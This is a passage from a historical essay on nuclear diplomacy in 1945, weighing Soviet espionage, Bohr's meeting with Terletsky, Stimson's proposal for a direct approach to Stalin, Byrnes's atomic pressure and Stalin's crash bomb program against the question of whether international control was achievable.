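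Veterans of Soviet intelligence like to say that they gave the Soviet bomb project a shortcut. Khariton replied that even the good intelligence obtained in 1945 required an enormous amount of work by Soviet physicists. According to Zubok's *Atomic Espionage and Its Soviet "Witnesses"*, the Russian foreign intelligence service itself conceded in May 1994 that espionage had played only a subsidiary role.

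Even with a stolen design, the Soviets had to produce plutonium and enriched uranium. They had trouble with both, and the bomb that Kurchatov had at first promised for 1947 came two years late. Captured uranium may have helped them as much as some of the spying did. In 1945 Khariton and another physicist tracked down 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that it saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

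All these figures are counterfactuals, and nobody can check them closely. But even by the largest, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1952, much sooner than the twenty years Groves had predicted. Bohr's claim that other countries would soon follow did not depend on espionage.

### The mission to Bohr

In his memoir *Special Tasks* (1994), Pavel Sudoplatov, who had headed Beria's atomic intelligence department, accused Bohr of knowingly helping the Soviet project. He wrote that the first Soviet reactor would not start in November 1945, that Beria's people sent the physicist Yakov Terletsky to Copenhagen for advice, and that Bohr pointed to the trouble spot on a drawing. If this were true, the best-known advocate of openness would have given secrets to the Soviet Union on his own.

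Terletsky traveled with an intelligence colonel and an interpreter, and carried a letter of introduction that Beria had made Kapitsa write. Kapitsa would normally have called the person he was introducing a friend, but he did not do so in this letter, which may have put Bohr on his guard. Bohr refused to meet in secret. According to his son Aage, who sat in on the conversations, Bohr also told Danish, British and American intelligence about the visit in advance.

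Bohr and Terletsky met on November 14 and 16. Terletsky had 22 questions, mostly technical, which Kurchatov and other physicists had prepared. He asked how the Americans separated uranium, what they used to slow down neutrons in their reactors, how often they removed the plutonium, and how many neutrons each splitting nucleus released. Bohr told him that the Americans used two well-known methods of separation on a gigantic scale and that their reactors used graphite. On the number of neutrons, he said only that it was more than two. He said he had not worked on the engineering, had never visited a plant, and did not know what the bombs dropped on Japan were made of.

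The final question, apparently about implosion, was whether the explosion worked by compressing the material. Bohr answered that compression was unnecessary. This was wrong for the Nagasaki bomb, so either he was being careful or his visitors garbled the answer. Soviet physicists who already had Fuchs's material would have learned nothing from his answer.

Terletsky also asked about defenses against the bomb. Bohr said there were none and repeated his case for international control. He doubted reports of a "super-bomb", though he said he would welcome one because people might then understand sooner that they had to cooperate.

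Beria sent Stalin the questions and answers with a covering memorandum and a half-page evaluation by Kurchatov. When these papers surfaced in 1994, they badly damaged Sudoplatov's story. The physicist Yuri Smirnov went through them in an article published alongside that of Zubok, and made several points against it:

- The Soviet Union had no reactor to repair. Kurchatov's team began preparing for its first one only in early 1946, and started it without complications that December.
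- Bohr's answers hardly went beyond the Smyth Report, the official account of the Manhattan Project that the American government had published in August. By the time of the meetings, the Soviets had a Russian translation ready for publication.
- Kurchatov singled out just one remark as worth further study, a theoretical comment on how the bomb explodes.
- Neither Beria nor Kurchatov mentioned an accident or a faulty reactor, although the file names Sudoplatov himself as the official responsible for the report.

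The record gives Bohr's answers as Terletsky and the interpreter reconstructed them from memory, and the interpreter did not understand physics. But the men who wrote it had good reason to boast to Stalin, and they would surely have said so if Bohr had rescued the reactor program.

*Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II*, a journal article, still repeats the accusation, treating the interview as the source of missing information that the Soviets needed for the bomb. Neither the questions and answers nor Kurchatov's evaluation supports this.

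Smirnov thought the trip's one real success was putting Bohr's argument for international control in front of Stalin. He reports no reaction from Stalin. This was hardly a fair test of Bohr's proposal, since it came three months after Hiroshima and from a private scientist who could not speak for any government.

### What disclosure could still have done

People who think the spying defeats Bohr's case argue that telling Stalin about the bomb would have achieved nothing because he already knew, and that a government that ran agents inside an ally's most secret laboratory was no partner for an open world. Bohr's defenders see Stalin's knowledge as a reason for openness. They argue that he could watch the Americans hiding the bomb from him and conclude that they meant to use it against him, while the secrecy protected little that he didn't already have.

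Part of the trouble is that disclosure could have served three separate purposes: informing Stalin, signaling American intentions, or opening talks.

By July 1945, telling Stalin about the bomb would have given him little that he didn't already know from his spies. He still lacked an accurate idea of its power and, if Holloway is right, did not know of the plan to use it on Japan. He would have learned more from an announcement in 1944, but this is a problem for Bohr's case for openness, because official confirmation from Roosevelt might have removed Beria's doubts about the spies' reports and persuaded Stalin to start a crash program a year earlier.

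The spying also reduced what Washington could expect in return for sharing its knowledge. Stimson hoped for Soviet concessions in return for frankness, but Stalin was already getting much of the physics without making any. Information flowed in only one direction, however. Three weeks after the Soviet test of August 1949, the CIA was still giving mid-1950 as the earliest likely date for a Soviet bomb. The openness Bohr proposed would have admitted outsiders to Soviet plants as well as American ones. Soviet spying did not make that access less valuable to the United States, but it did give Stalin less reason to agree to it.

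Secrecy had kept the British findings from Germany, which mattered a great deal during the war, but it did much less against the Soviet Union. If the spies saved the Soviets one to three years, perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb by about that long, and the secrecy Groves achieved was far from perfect.

A message can still signal goodwill when the listener already knows its contents. Holloway thinks Truman might have reduced some of the bomb's poisonous effect on relations by telling Stalin what Stalin already knew. Three Soviet officials who were at Potsdam, including Molotov, described Stalin's reaction to Truman's vague remark in their memoirs. They recalled him saying something like the Soviet project must speed up, or that the Americans would try to use the bomb to shape the peace.

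That fits the defenders' argument, but it doesn't prove that silence was to blame. Stalin might have reacted to the bomb the same way however he had heard of it, and Holloway concedes that Stalin would probably have taken a franker statement as a threat. Stalin had also been running his own uranium project since 1942 without telling his allies.

Timing also weakens the case for openness. American silence could have offended Stalin in 1944 only if he took his spies' reports seriously then, and the small size of Kurchatov's laboratory suggests that he didn't. He had more reason to by the summer of 1945, but by then any message would have arrived along with the bomb, which was what Bohr had warned against. The Americans would also have given up very little by telling Stalin what his spies had already reported, and a suspicious man could have discounted the gesture for that reason, whereas an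 invitation to visit the plants would have been harder to dismiss.

The spying does not rule out talks. If anything, it meant the Americans had to begin them, since Stalin could not admit what he knew. Holloway imagines Truman telling Stalin that each country knew the other was working on the atomic bomb and that they needed to discuss how to handle it after the war. If Stalin had then asked for details, Truman could have refused to give them.

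Holloway doubts that such talks would have produced international control. He began his book sympathetic to Bohr's view and finished it unconvinced. He thinks that the American monopoly itself alarmed Stalin, and that Stalin would have wanted a Soviet bomb to end it even if the Americans had kept him informed. This is a much better argument that no deal was available than the fact that Stalin already knew about the bomb project from his spies.

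The United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other throughout the Cold War and still signed arms agreements, beginning with the partial test ban of 1963, so the complaint that a spying state could not be a partner does not hold. The spying does show that neither could have relied on the other's word, but Bohr had not asked them to.

The mission to Copenhagen is more troubling for Bohr's case for openness. Beria told Stalin that Bohr's fame as a supporter of international scientific exchange gave grounds for sending agents to him under a pretext. Beria, who ran the Soviet atomic project, saw a scientist's belief in openness as a chance to collect intelligence. Kapitsa's view was closer to Bohr's. He told Molotov that seeing atomic energy only as a weapon was as absurd as seeing electricity mainly as a power source for the electric chair. He left the project in December 1945, a few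 weeks after complaining to Stalin about Beria. Any exchange of scientists or visits by inspectors would have had to go through Beria's organization.

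## Washington's choice in autumn 1945 between a direct approach and atomic pressure

Three weeks after Stalin created Beria's committee, Henry Stimson asked Truman to make Stalin an offer. Stimson was nearly 78, had suffered a small heart attack just after Hiroshima, and was about to retire as secretary of war. While resting in the Adirondacks in August, he and his assistant secretary, John McCloy, had begun a memorandum on the bomb and Russia. Stimson dated it September 11 and, according to Chace, insisted that he and Truman read it through together the next day.

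### Stimson's memorandum

Stimson had wavered all summer. On July 4, according to minutes quoted in a Macmillan book extract, he thought that saying nothing about the bomb at Potsdam might damage frankness among the Allies. At Potsdam he grew more cautious. In a paper later published by the State Department, he suggested waiting until Russia put into effect a constitution protecting individual liberty.

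In September Stimson dropped that condition. In the covering letter to his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he explained that he still wanted Russia to become freer but no longer believed the bomb could force the change. He thought the Russians would resent the demand enough to make an agreement less likely, and he now hoped that working with them on the bomb would speed up reform.

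Stimson's memorandum starts from the fact that Britain was already a partner in the bomb and the Soviet Union was not. Unless the Americans invited the Soviets in, Stimson expected a secret and rather desperate arms race, and he thought it might have begun already. He cared much more about how the two countries would be getting along when the Soviet Union built a bomb than about whether that took four years or twenty. If the Americans went on negotiating about other things with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", he thought, Soviet distrust would grow and the Americans might never get the agreement they needed.

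He suggested that an American approach might lead to these terms:

- The United States would stop improving and manufacturing bombs, provided the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same.
- It would impound the bombs it already had, provided all three governments promised never to use one in war unless all three consented.
- The three countries might also share future benefits of atomic energy for commercial or humanitarian purposes.

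These were large concessions. The second would have given Stalin a veto over any American use of the bomb. Stimson also left a large gap by not explaining how anyone would know that the Soviets had stopped work. In June he had described to Truman an international committee with complete power to inspect. In September he wrote instead that the way to make a man trustworthy is to trust him. He admitted that this was a gamble on Soviet good faith and that the Soviets might get the bomb a little sooner.

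Stimson called the method of approach the most important point in the program. He thought the United States had to make the offer directly to Moscow, with British backing. He believed the Soviets would not take a proposal seriously if it came from many small nations that had shown little power or responsibility in the war, and that they would dislike the loose debates of a conference. France and China could join later, and the United Nations would come last. He also wanted to make the offer before repeated threats or near threats in the peace negotiations spoiled it. But he set no date, recommending action only when "our immediate political considerations" made it appropriate.

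Truman told him that he agreed about taking Russia into America's confidence, and invited him to put the case to the cabinet.

### The cabinet debates the secret

The cabinet met on September 21, Stimson's last day in office. The official notes, Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), give each person's position in a line or two.

Seven people backed Stimson or deferred to his judgment. They included Dean Acheson, who was standing in for Byrnes, and Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, also leaned toward Stimson's view. He asked whether the country should follow "the line of bitterness" or the line of peace, and said that nobody could restrain science. Abe Fortas of the Interior Department pointed out that the bomb would not stay secret for long once industry used atomic energy.

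Three people opposed Stimson's idea. Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, feared that the United States would give everything and receive nothing. He thought it would then have to share every other war gadget, and he recalled how the country had scrapped its navy and gone to sleep until the Japanese attack. The attorney general, Tom Clark, wanted to keep carrying a big stick, and Clinton Anderson, the agriculture secretary, wanted to hang on to the secret. Three others wanted to wait. One of them, J. A. Krug, agreed with Stimson but asked for a six-month cooling-off period.

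These notes don't fit the usual accounts of the meeting very well. The U.S. Department of Energy calls the cabinet unenthusiastic, and Chace describes James Forrestal, the navy secretary, as the fiercest opponent. In the notes, Forrestal says only that there were military and civilian viewpoints to consider and that he would send a memorandum. His real opinion was much stronger, since he regarded the bomb as "the property of the American people" and doubted that anyone could trust the Soviets. The notes are brief and may leave out a good deal, but they don't show a cabinet opposed to Stimson.

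It is less clear what Stimson's supporters thought they were supporting. According to the notes, Stimson opened by distinguishing scientific from industrial knowledge and said that the secret would come out anyway. Truman added that he was thinking only of exchanging scientific knowledge. Nobody in the notes mentions stopping production, impounding the existing bombs, or approaching Moscow before going to the United Nations. Acheson later complained that the discussion had been unworthy of the subject.

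Someone then leaked an account of the meeting. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret* relayed a *New York Times* report that the cabinet had considered a proposal by Wallace to reveal the secret of the bomb to Russia. The army and navy reportedly wanted to tell nobody until there was an antidote. In a second version, *Atomic Bomb*, Wallace argues that giving Russia the secret would place it under a perpetual obligation. The official notes don't record him saying anything like this, but the public now understood the question as whether to give Stalin the bomb.

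### The written answers

Truman asked everyone to send him their views in writing. Patterson's answer was the closest to Stimson's. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* repeated and endorsed all of Stimson's terms, including the halt and the impounding. Patterson reported that the scientists, industrialists and officers who knew the work best had no doubt that Russia could build a bomb unaided within four to twenty years. The American monopoly would therefore last twenty years at most, and he thought this should guide American policy. He also pointed out that Stimson had not proposed revealing how to produce the weapon.

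Acheson's reply reached the White House four days after the meeting, and an archive has it among the Truman papers as *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*. He agreed that the approach should go to Moscow first, after consultation with Britain, but he changed the plan in several ways:

- The countries would exchange scientific information gradually and work together on atomic power.
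- They would renounce further destructive development of the bomb, with enough inspection to give each side confidence in the other. This filled the main gap in Stimson's draft.
- The opening talks would disclose nothing substantial that the government had not already made public.
- Truman would explain the policy to Congress at the start, report back on the negotiations, and ask for whatever legislation an agreement required.

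Acheson also considered how American policy looked from Moscow. He wrote that the Soviets would inevitably see the joint work of the United States, Britain and Canada as a combination against them, and that a government so conscious of power would try to restore the power it had lost. He warned that if the United States called itself a trustee for the world, the Soviets would see this as nothing more than a policy of exclusion. Truman had already used that language after the bombing of Japan, when, according to the Arms Control Association, he said that Americans "must constitute ourselves trustees of this new force".

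Vannevar Bush also supported exchanging scientific knowledge. He told Truman that doing so would not give away the bomb, because the secret lay mostly in the details of construction and manufacture. By the end of September, the outgoing and incoming secretaries of war, the acting secretary of state and Truman's chief wartime scientist had all recommended that he make some kind of opening to the Soviet Union.

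### Byrnes and the bomb in his pocket

James Byrnes, the secretary of state, preferred a tacit form of atomic diplomacy instead. Before he left for London, he told McCloy that the Russians were sensitive only to power. He expected that having the bomb would get him tangible results there, even if he never expressly threatened anyone. When Stimson spoke to him on September 4, he found Byrnes very much against any attempt to cooperate with Stalin.

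Atomic pressure gained Byrnes little. The foreign ministers met from September 11 to October 2, according to the U.S. State Department's *First Session of the Council of Foreign Ministers*. Molotov joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, refused to make concessions on Romania and Bulgaria, and let the conference end without an agreement. Pressure might have worked differently over a year than it did in three weeks, but Byrnes had predicted quick results.

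Byrnes came home from London wanting to postpone the subject. He met the secretaries of war and the navy on October 10, and extracts from their discussion survive in the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945). Byrnes said he had begged Stimson before the London conference not to recommend international consultation, and that he now felt closest to the views of General Groves. He wanted no international discussion of the bomb until the powers had seen whether they could "work out a decent peace". He worried that Molotov would quote Truman's words back at him and demand to talk about control. Forrestal asked whether they were going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper".

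Stimson had argued for the opposite order. He thought there would be no decent peace unless the two governments first dealt with the bomb. His view still had some support that month. In a U.S. State Department record of October 23, one official calls his memorandum the sound approach.

### What Truman said in public

Truman gave each side something in his message to Congress on October 3. The message followed Acheson's reasoning, and Acheson's assistant, Herbert Marks, had drafted the opening. Truman called for international arrangements that would lead, if possible, to countries renouncing the bomb. He proposed talks first with Britain and Canada, then with other nations. Acheson believed this still left room for an approach to Moscow.

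A few days later Truman spoke to reporters at Reelfoot Lake in Tennessee. He said the real American secret was know-how, as with the B-29 bomber, and that he would not share it. If other countries caught up, they would have to do it "on their own hook". He also said that plain talk with Stalin at Potsdam had cleared up misunderstandings and could do so again. On October 27, in a Navy Day speech in New York, he described American possession of the bomb as a sacred trust, the kind of language Acheson had warned him about a month earlier.

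The Soviet government could follow much of this in the newspapers. In October, TASS, the Soviet news agency, prepared a digest of American press reports about the bomb. It included a speech in which the physicist Arthur Compton said that the United States had many secret technical methods. Moscow received no private message explaining what Truman meant by his various statements.

### The Washington Declaration and the Gouzenko affair

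In late August, Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill as British prime minister in July, was convinced that he, Truman and Stalin should consult one another directly about the bomb. By November, with Britain preparing to develop its own bomb, he wanted to take the matter to the United Nations.

Byrnes had reached the same conclusion. He prepared for Attlee's visit without consulting Acheson and turned to Bush, who designed a three-stage plan for the United Nations to run. It would begin with an exchange of basic science, move on to inspection, and end with countries setting aside their atomic material for peaceful use. Bush wanted to work with the Soviets, but in Chace's account Byrnes liked the plan because it spared him from asking Moscow what it would accept. It also let the Americans keep their technical lead in the meantime.

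On November 15 Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, signed the Washington Declaration. They offered to exchange basic scientific information with any country that would do the same, but would withhold the practical details until enforceable safeguards existed. They asked for a United Nations commission to propose, in separate stages, ways of controlling atomic energy, eliminating atomic weapons from national arsenals, and inspecting for violations. Chace reports that nobody at the meeting suggested talks with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union learned what the three had decided from a public announcement. Stimson had wanted to reach an agreement with Britain and the Soviet Union first and bring in the United Nations afterwards.

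The next day the same three leaders initialed a secret paper promising one another "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. By the following May they were arguing over what the phrase meant (Acheson 1946, *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*). The Americans were reluctant to go on sharing, and Roitto (2015) suggests that they practiced atomic diplomacy against Britain too. The Soviets therefore faced a looser alliance than Stimson and Acheson feared, though Moscow had no reason to know it.

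All three leaders also knew by then about Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa who had defected on September 5 with documents that exposed a spy ring. One of its members was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who worked on the atomic project in Canada. King traveled to Washington to tell Truman on September 30, and the governments kept the case secret for months.

The dates don't support some writers' view that the Gouzenko affair ended cooperation in the autumn. The cabinet had already debated Stimson's proposal when King saw Truman, and Truman's message to Congress three days after King's visit still called for international arrangements. In the published extracts of the October 10 meeting, the three secretaries give several reasons for delay, but spying is not among them. Some officials in Washington also already knew about Soviet espionage, which Stimson had discussed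 with Roosevelt in December 1944. The affair may have made Truman, Attlee and King less willing to approach Stalin in November, though Byrnes and Attlee had other reasons for preferring the United Nations. It did far more damage after it became public in February 1946, when Congress was working on atomic legislation.

### Moscow, December 1945

Byrnes changed course again. In October he had opposed international talks about the bomb, but in December he flew to Moscow to ask Stalin and Molotov to sponsor the new United Nations commission. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, went along reluctantly.

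The Soviets agreed at once to the commission, insisting only that it answer to the Security Council. They had a veto there and, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *International Control*, could halt anything they found objectionable. James Conant, who had come as Byrnes's scientific adviser, wrote to Bush that to everyone's surprise the Russians had not argued.

In one respect this looks like the direct approach Stimson had asked for, since the Americans brought up the bomb with the Soviet leadership before the United Nations had debated it. But Byrnes brought only a procedure that the three Western governments had already announced. Nobody at the conference asked about the others' atomic policies or mentioned stopping production. Even this modest step angered people at home. Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called it "one more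 American giveaway" in a letter to his wife and demanded that Congress approve the results.

### Did Truman have a policy of atomic pressure?

In *Why We Dropped the Bomb*, a 1965 summary of his book, Alperovitz argues that Washington did use atomic pressure, at least in the summer of 1945. He says Truman soon abandoned Roosevelt's policy of cooperating with Stalin and took a tougher line, aiming to make the Soviets accept American plans for Central and Eastern Europe. He believes the bomb accounts for much of this shift. He relies heavily on Stimson's diary, and also cites Byrnes's later remark that by early autumn Soviet leaders could understandably feel that American policy had changed. He sees Stalin as cautious in these months, and gives the example of Hungary, where the Communists lost free elections that autumn.

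He is more careful about what followed. He acknowledges that he does not try to explain why Soviet policy later hardened, and says historians need more research to test Stimson's judgment that the bomb dominated relations between the two countries. So even the founding text of this debate does not claim a deal was available.

Byrnes's hip-pocket remark is good evidence that he intended atomic diplomacy, but evidence that Truman had a settled policy is harder to find. On September 21 Truman told the cabinet that relations with Russia were improving and that a lasting peace required mutual trust. According to Truman Library notes, Truman admitted at a later meeting, while Byrnes was preparing for Moscow, that he didn't know how many bombs the country had. A president coordinating a campaign of nuclear pressure would probably have asked. But Byrnes's method could work without a large arsenal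 or an attentive president, as long as the Soviets were worried.

Wilson Miscamble, a historian who defends Truman, writes in *Byrnes, the Soviets, and the American Atomic Monopoly* that Truman drifted toward domestic politics without any formal decision, while Byrnes saw himself as the main player abroad. Drift explains Truman's actions that autumn better than a plan does. In little more than three months, he agreed with Stimson, sent a message that Acheson's office had helped to write, refused to share know-how, and let Byrnes first shelve the subject and then take it to Moscow.

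Bernstein disagrees with Alperovitz about where the policy came from. In *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb*, he traces it to Roosevelt, who understood that powerful weapons could strengthen American power and influence the peace. On this reading, Truman inherited the idea of using the bomb as leverage.

The disagreement matters for the most hopeful counterfactual about 1945, in which Roosevelt lives. Chace thinks he might well have made the early approach to Moscow that Stimson wanted, and quotes Bundy's similar opinion. But Roosevelt had the chance to try something like it for more than a year and chose secrecy every time. Hiroshima might have changed his mind, as it changed Stimson's, though his record gives little reason to expect it.

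Herken (1980), in *The Winning Weapon*, argues that Truman's government, whatever its motives, was under an illusion in thinking the bomb would win the contest with the Soviets. This seems right about Byrnes and Groves. Waiting for a decent peace made sense for Byrnes only if the monopoly lasted, and he told McCloy it would be a long time before the Soviets caught up. Stimson and Patterson had told Truman it could take as little as four years, which proved correct. Herken's point shows that delay was more harmful than Byrnes thought. It doesn't show that Washington missed an agreement, because it leaves open what Stalin would have done with an earlier offer.

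### How much room Truman had

Defenders of Truman can point to public opinion. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, pollsters found in late September that about seven in ten Americans opposed sharing atomic secrets with other countries, as did more than nine in ten of the members of Congress they asked. Senator Tom Connally, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted complete secrecy.

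These numbers are less decisive than they look, because neither Stimson nor Acheson had proposed to hand over the design of the bomb. Chace believes Truman could have explained this to the public and then tried the direct approach. That may be too optimistic, since Stimson's terms could have been even less popular than sharing the design. Truman would have had to tell a country that had just used the bomb to win a war that it would stop making bombs, lock up the ones it had, and get Stalin's consent before using one. A treaty on those lines would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

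Truman did not need a vote in Congress to find out whether Stalin was interested. He could have sent Harriman or a special envoy to ask, before any agreement existed for Congress to reject. The British would probably not have stopped him in September, when Attlee himself had just been thinking of three-way talks. As late as November, Time reported that the British government was willing, even anxious, to be the junior partner of the United States. So even if the politics of 1945 may have kept Truman from concluding Stimson's bargain, they don't explain why he never raised it with Stalin.

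This makes the direct approach a fairly strong example of an unexplored alternative, although Truman read the memorandum with its author and raised the subject with his cabinet. The cabinet discussed sharing science, but nobody seems to have studied the halt in production or the promise of joint consent as a policy.

### Why Stalin might have said yes and meant no

Chace says that the two countries "might well have reached an agreement" if Truman had followed Stimson and Acheson's advice. He acknowledges that Stalin had ordered Kurchatov in August to build a bomb as fast as possible, but argues that their proposal was meant to remove the threat behind that order, so Stalin's views could have changed. That is possible, but Chace cites no Soviet document suggesting that they would have.

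The terms of Stimson's offer give a reason to doubt that it would have worked, because they were more attractive to a Soviet government that planned to break them than to one that planned to keep them. If both countries had stopped work in the autumn of 1945, the United States would still have had its plants, its experienced engineers and a few impounded bombs, while the Soviet Union would have had none of these. Stalin would have had to accept that disadvantage indefinitely if he honored the agreement, but he could have caught up by cheating while the Americans stood still. The Americans would have found it hard to cheat in return, because Congress and the press would sooner or later have noticed that the plants were running again. Soviet laboratories faced no such scrutiny at home, and American intelligence could not see into them.

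The Moscow conference is consistent with this suspicion. The Soviets readily accepted a commission that could do nothing without their consent, and they might have accepted a promise that nobody could check just as readily. But they might also have been genuinely interested. Byrnes asked nothing substantial of them, so their quick agreement doesn't prove either explanation.

Acheson's version was better in this respect because he made inspection a condition. But Stalin would have found it much harder to accept, since it would have let foreigners into a secret program that Beria ran. The Americans also didn't know how to make inspection work. An official paper in the U.S. State Department files conceded that no realistic system was yet apparent for stopping a country with atomic industry from making bombs, and urged the government to keep looking. Bush and Conant had called for inspectors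 with unimpeded access a year earlier, but by the end of 1945 nobody in Washington had worked out what the inspectors would need to see, or what the United States would have to open to inspection in return.

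## Stalin's decision to build the atomic bomb

Stalin had already decided to build an atomic bomb as fast as he could when Truman's advisers were arguing over whether to make him an offer. Anyone who thinks a deal was available in 1945 has to explain what could have changed Stalin's mind.

### From a laboratory to an industry

Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that he estimated the whole Soviet project employed about 1,000 people in early 1945, perhaps fewer. In May, when Beria and Kurchatov asked for 400 more staff, the government also ordered more uranium ore and planned a new Moscow institute to process it.

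The project remained small until August 20, when the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), the small wartime cabinet that Stalin chaired, issued the decree on Beria's committee over his signature. Much of it concerns how to get around the rest of the Soviet bureaucracy:

- Beria's Special Committee would supervise all atomic work, including "the development and production of an atomic bomb". Besides the scientists, the nine members included Georgy Malenkov, a senior party official, and Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of state planning.
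- A new First Main Directorate would run the institutes and factories. Its head, Boris Vannikov, gave up his post as commissar of munitions to take the job.
- Nobody could interfere with the directorate, or even ask about its work, without special permission from Stalin's cabinet.
- The committee would look for uranium at home and exploit deposits in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries.
- Beria would organize more spying on foreign bombs and uranium plants.

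On the evening of January 25, 1946, Stalin, Molotov and Beria talked to Kurchatov for about an hour. Kurchatov (1946), in *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, recorded that Stalin called small-scale work a waste of time and advised him to work "broadly, on a Russian scale" without looking for the cheapest methods. Stalin thought Soviet scientists were too modest to notice how badly they lived. He said the state had suffered but could still let several thousand people live very well, with their own cars and country houses. Somebody in the room also doubted whether Kapitsa and three other leading physicists were working for the good of the Motherland.

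Stalin also wanted Kurchatov to make full use of German people, equipment and factories. One of the Germans, Nikolaus Riehl, helped set up the plant that made uranium metal for the reactors and later received the highest Soviet honor. On April 9, the USSR Council of Ministers (1946) ordered that part of Kurchatov's laboratory become a separate bureau for designing the bomb, though its official purpose was to develop jet engines.

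Finding uranium was harder. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where most of it would come from. It knew of some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and an old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia that would not yield much. In December, Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. But in 1946 the Soviets found very large deposits in the Erzgebirge, in their zone of Germany, and most of the uranium for the early project came from Eastern Europe.

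By 1951, according to official figures that Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in some way:

- about 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany
- more than 100,000 prospected for uranium or mined it in the Soviet Union
- more than 200,000 worked in construction
- about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment and plutonium plants, and similar places.

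Soviet officials called the bomb "Problem Number One" in their internal papers, and they appear to have meant it, given how many people they assigned to it when the country had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war and its western part was in ruins. About half of those assigned were looking for uranium or mining it.

### Why Stalin feared pressure more than attack

Stalin did not expect the United States to attack him soon. The Americans were sending their soldiers home, and nobody wanted another war. Holloway thinks Stalin expected the next big war in twenty or thirty years, after Germany and Japan had recovered as Germany had after 1918. He wanted to be ready for it, so he spent heavily on rockets, radar and jet engines as well as the bomb. In a speech in February 1946 he said that wars were inevitable as long as imperialism existed. Many people in the West took this to mean he was willing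 to start one, an interpretation Holloway considers too alarmist.

Stalin's immediate worry was political. Roosevelt and Churchill had promised him territory and rights in the Far East if he joined the war against Japan. After Hiroshima he brought his attack on Japan forward by two days, in case the war ended before he could claim these gains. He believed that Japan was already beaten and that the Americans had dropped the bomb partly to cheat him of them and to frighten him into accepting their terms in Europe.

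In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says that Stalin became, if anything, more difficult, because he thought one concession would show the Americans that atomic diplomacy worked and they would then demand others. In 1946 Stalin told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

Stalin's cables from this period are the best evidence of how he thought about pressure from the Allies. Pechatnov (1999) published long extracts from his correspondence with Molotov and other leaders in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*. In September 1945, when the foreign ministers were deadlocked in London, Stalin told Molotov to show "complete adamancy". He added that if the conference failed, the failure would be Byrnes's, and they should not grieve over it.

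The best-known of these cables is the one of December 9. Stalin had spent several weeks at his house near the Black Sea, furious with Molotov for being soft on the West. Molotov had relaxed the censorship of foreign reporters and allowed *Pravda* to print a speech in which Churchill praised Stalin. On Stalin's orders, three colleagues summoned Molotov and read him a cable saying that Stalin could no longer accept him as first deputy, and Molotov wept. Three days later, in the December 9 cable, Stalin let him back into the inner circle. He told all four men that with partners such as the United States and Britain, "we cannot achieve anything serious if we begin to give in to intimidation", and that they should follow a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness" at the coming conference in Moscow.

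Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, treats this phrase as Stalin's answer to the bomb. That reading is reasonable, but the passages Pechatnov prints are about elections in Bulgaria and Yugoslavia, the foreign press, and which countries should attend the conference, and they do not mention the bomb. Stalin also wanted to control Romania and Bulgaria, which gave him reason to be stubborn over them regardless of atomic weapons. The cable is very good evidence of how he responded to pressure in general, but only indirect evidence of what he thought about the bomb.

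The correspondence helps to explain why the Soviets agreed so easily that December to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Pechatnov counts this among their concessions at a conference that still went well for them overall because it opened the way for the West to recognize the governments of Romania and Bulgaria.

At a Kremlin banquet on Christmas Eve, Molotov joked that Conant might have an atomic bomb in his waistcoat pocket. Stalin cut him off, saying that the bomb was too serious to joke about and that they must work together to use this great invention for peace. Some of the Western guests wondered whether the two men had staged the scene. Stalin may have meant what he said, but a month later he told Kurchatov not to worry about the cost of building a Soviet bomb.

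### The case that no offer would have stopped him

Craig and Radchenko largely agree with Holloway that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans did. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, they think Stalin was sure the Americans meant to use the bomb against his country, and that he "would stop at nothing" to build one. A review of their book in Times Higher Education remarks that Henry Stimson had no counterpart in Moscow.

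The dates support this view. Because the August decree came before Stimson's memorandum, a direct approach would have had to persuade Stalin to cancel a crash program already under way. Kurchatov's notes show Stalin expanding the program in January without limiting its cost, which seems odd if he expected to give it up in a deal.

The December cable suggests another obstacle. Stalin could easily have seen Stimson's proposed halt as giving in to the country that had the bomb, and he had just told his closest colleagues never to do that.

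Stalin also kept working on the bomb while his diplomats negotiated. On June 19, 1946, the Soviet Union proposed a ban on atomic weapons at the United Nations. Two days later the USSR Council of Ministers (1946) approved a plan for the new design bureau to copy both types of American bomb. This shows that Stalin was not prepared to wait for the result of the talks. It doesn't prove that the proposal was insincere, because the Americans were also making bombs during the talks.

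Forty years after the talks, Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet proposal, was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. People who think that no deal was available can cite this. But Gromyko added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, and he did not say what Stalin would have done if he had believed that Truman would.

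According to FPRI's description, *Inside the Kremlin's Cold War*, by Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov, argues that Soviet leaders did not seek a conflict with the United States but failed to prevent one. A cautious Stalin who hoped to avoid war could still have refused to accept an American monopoly on the bomb.

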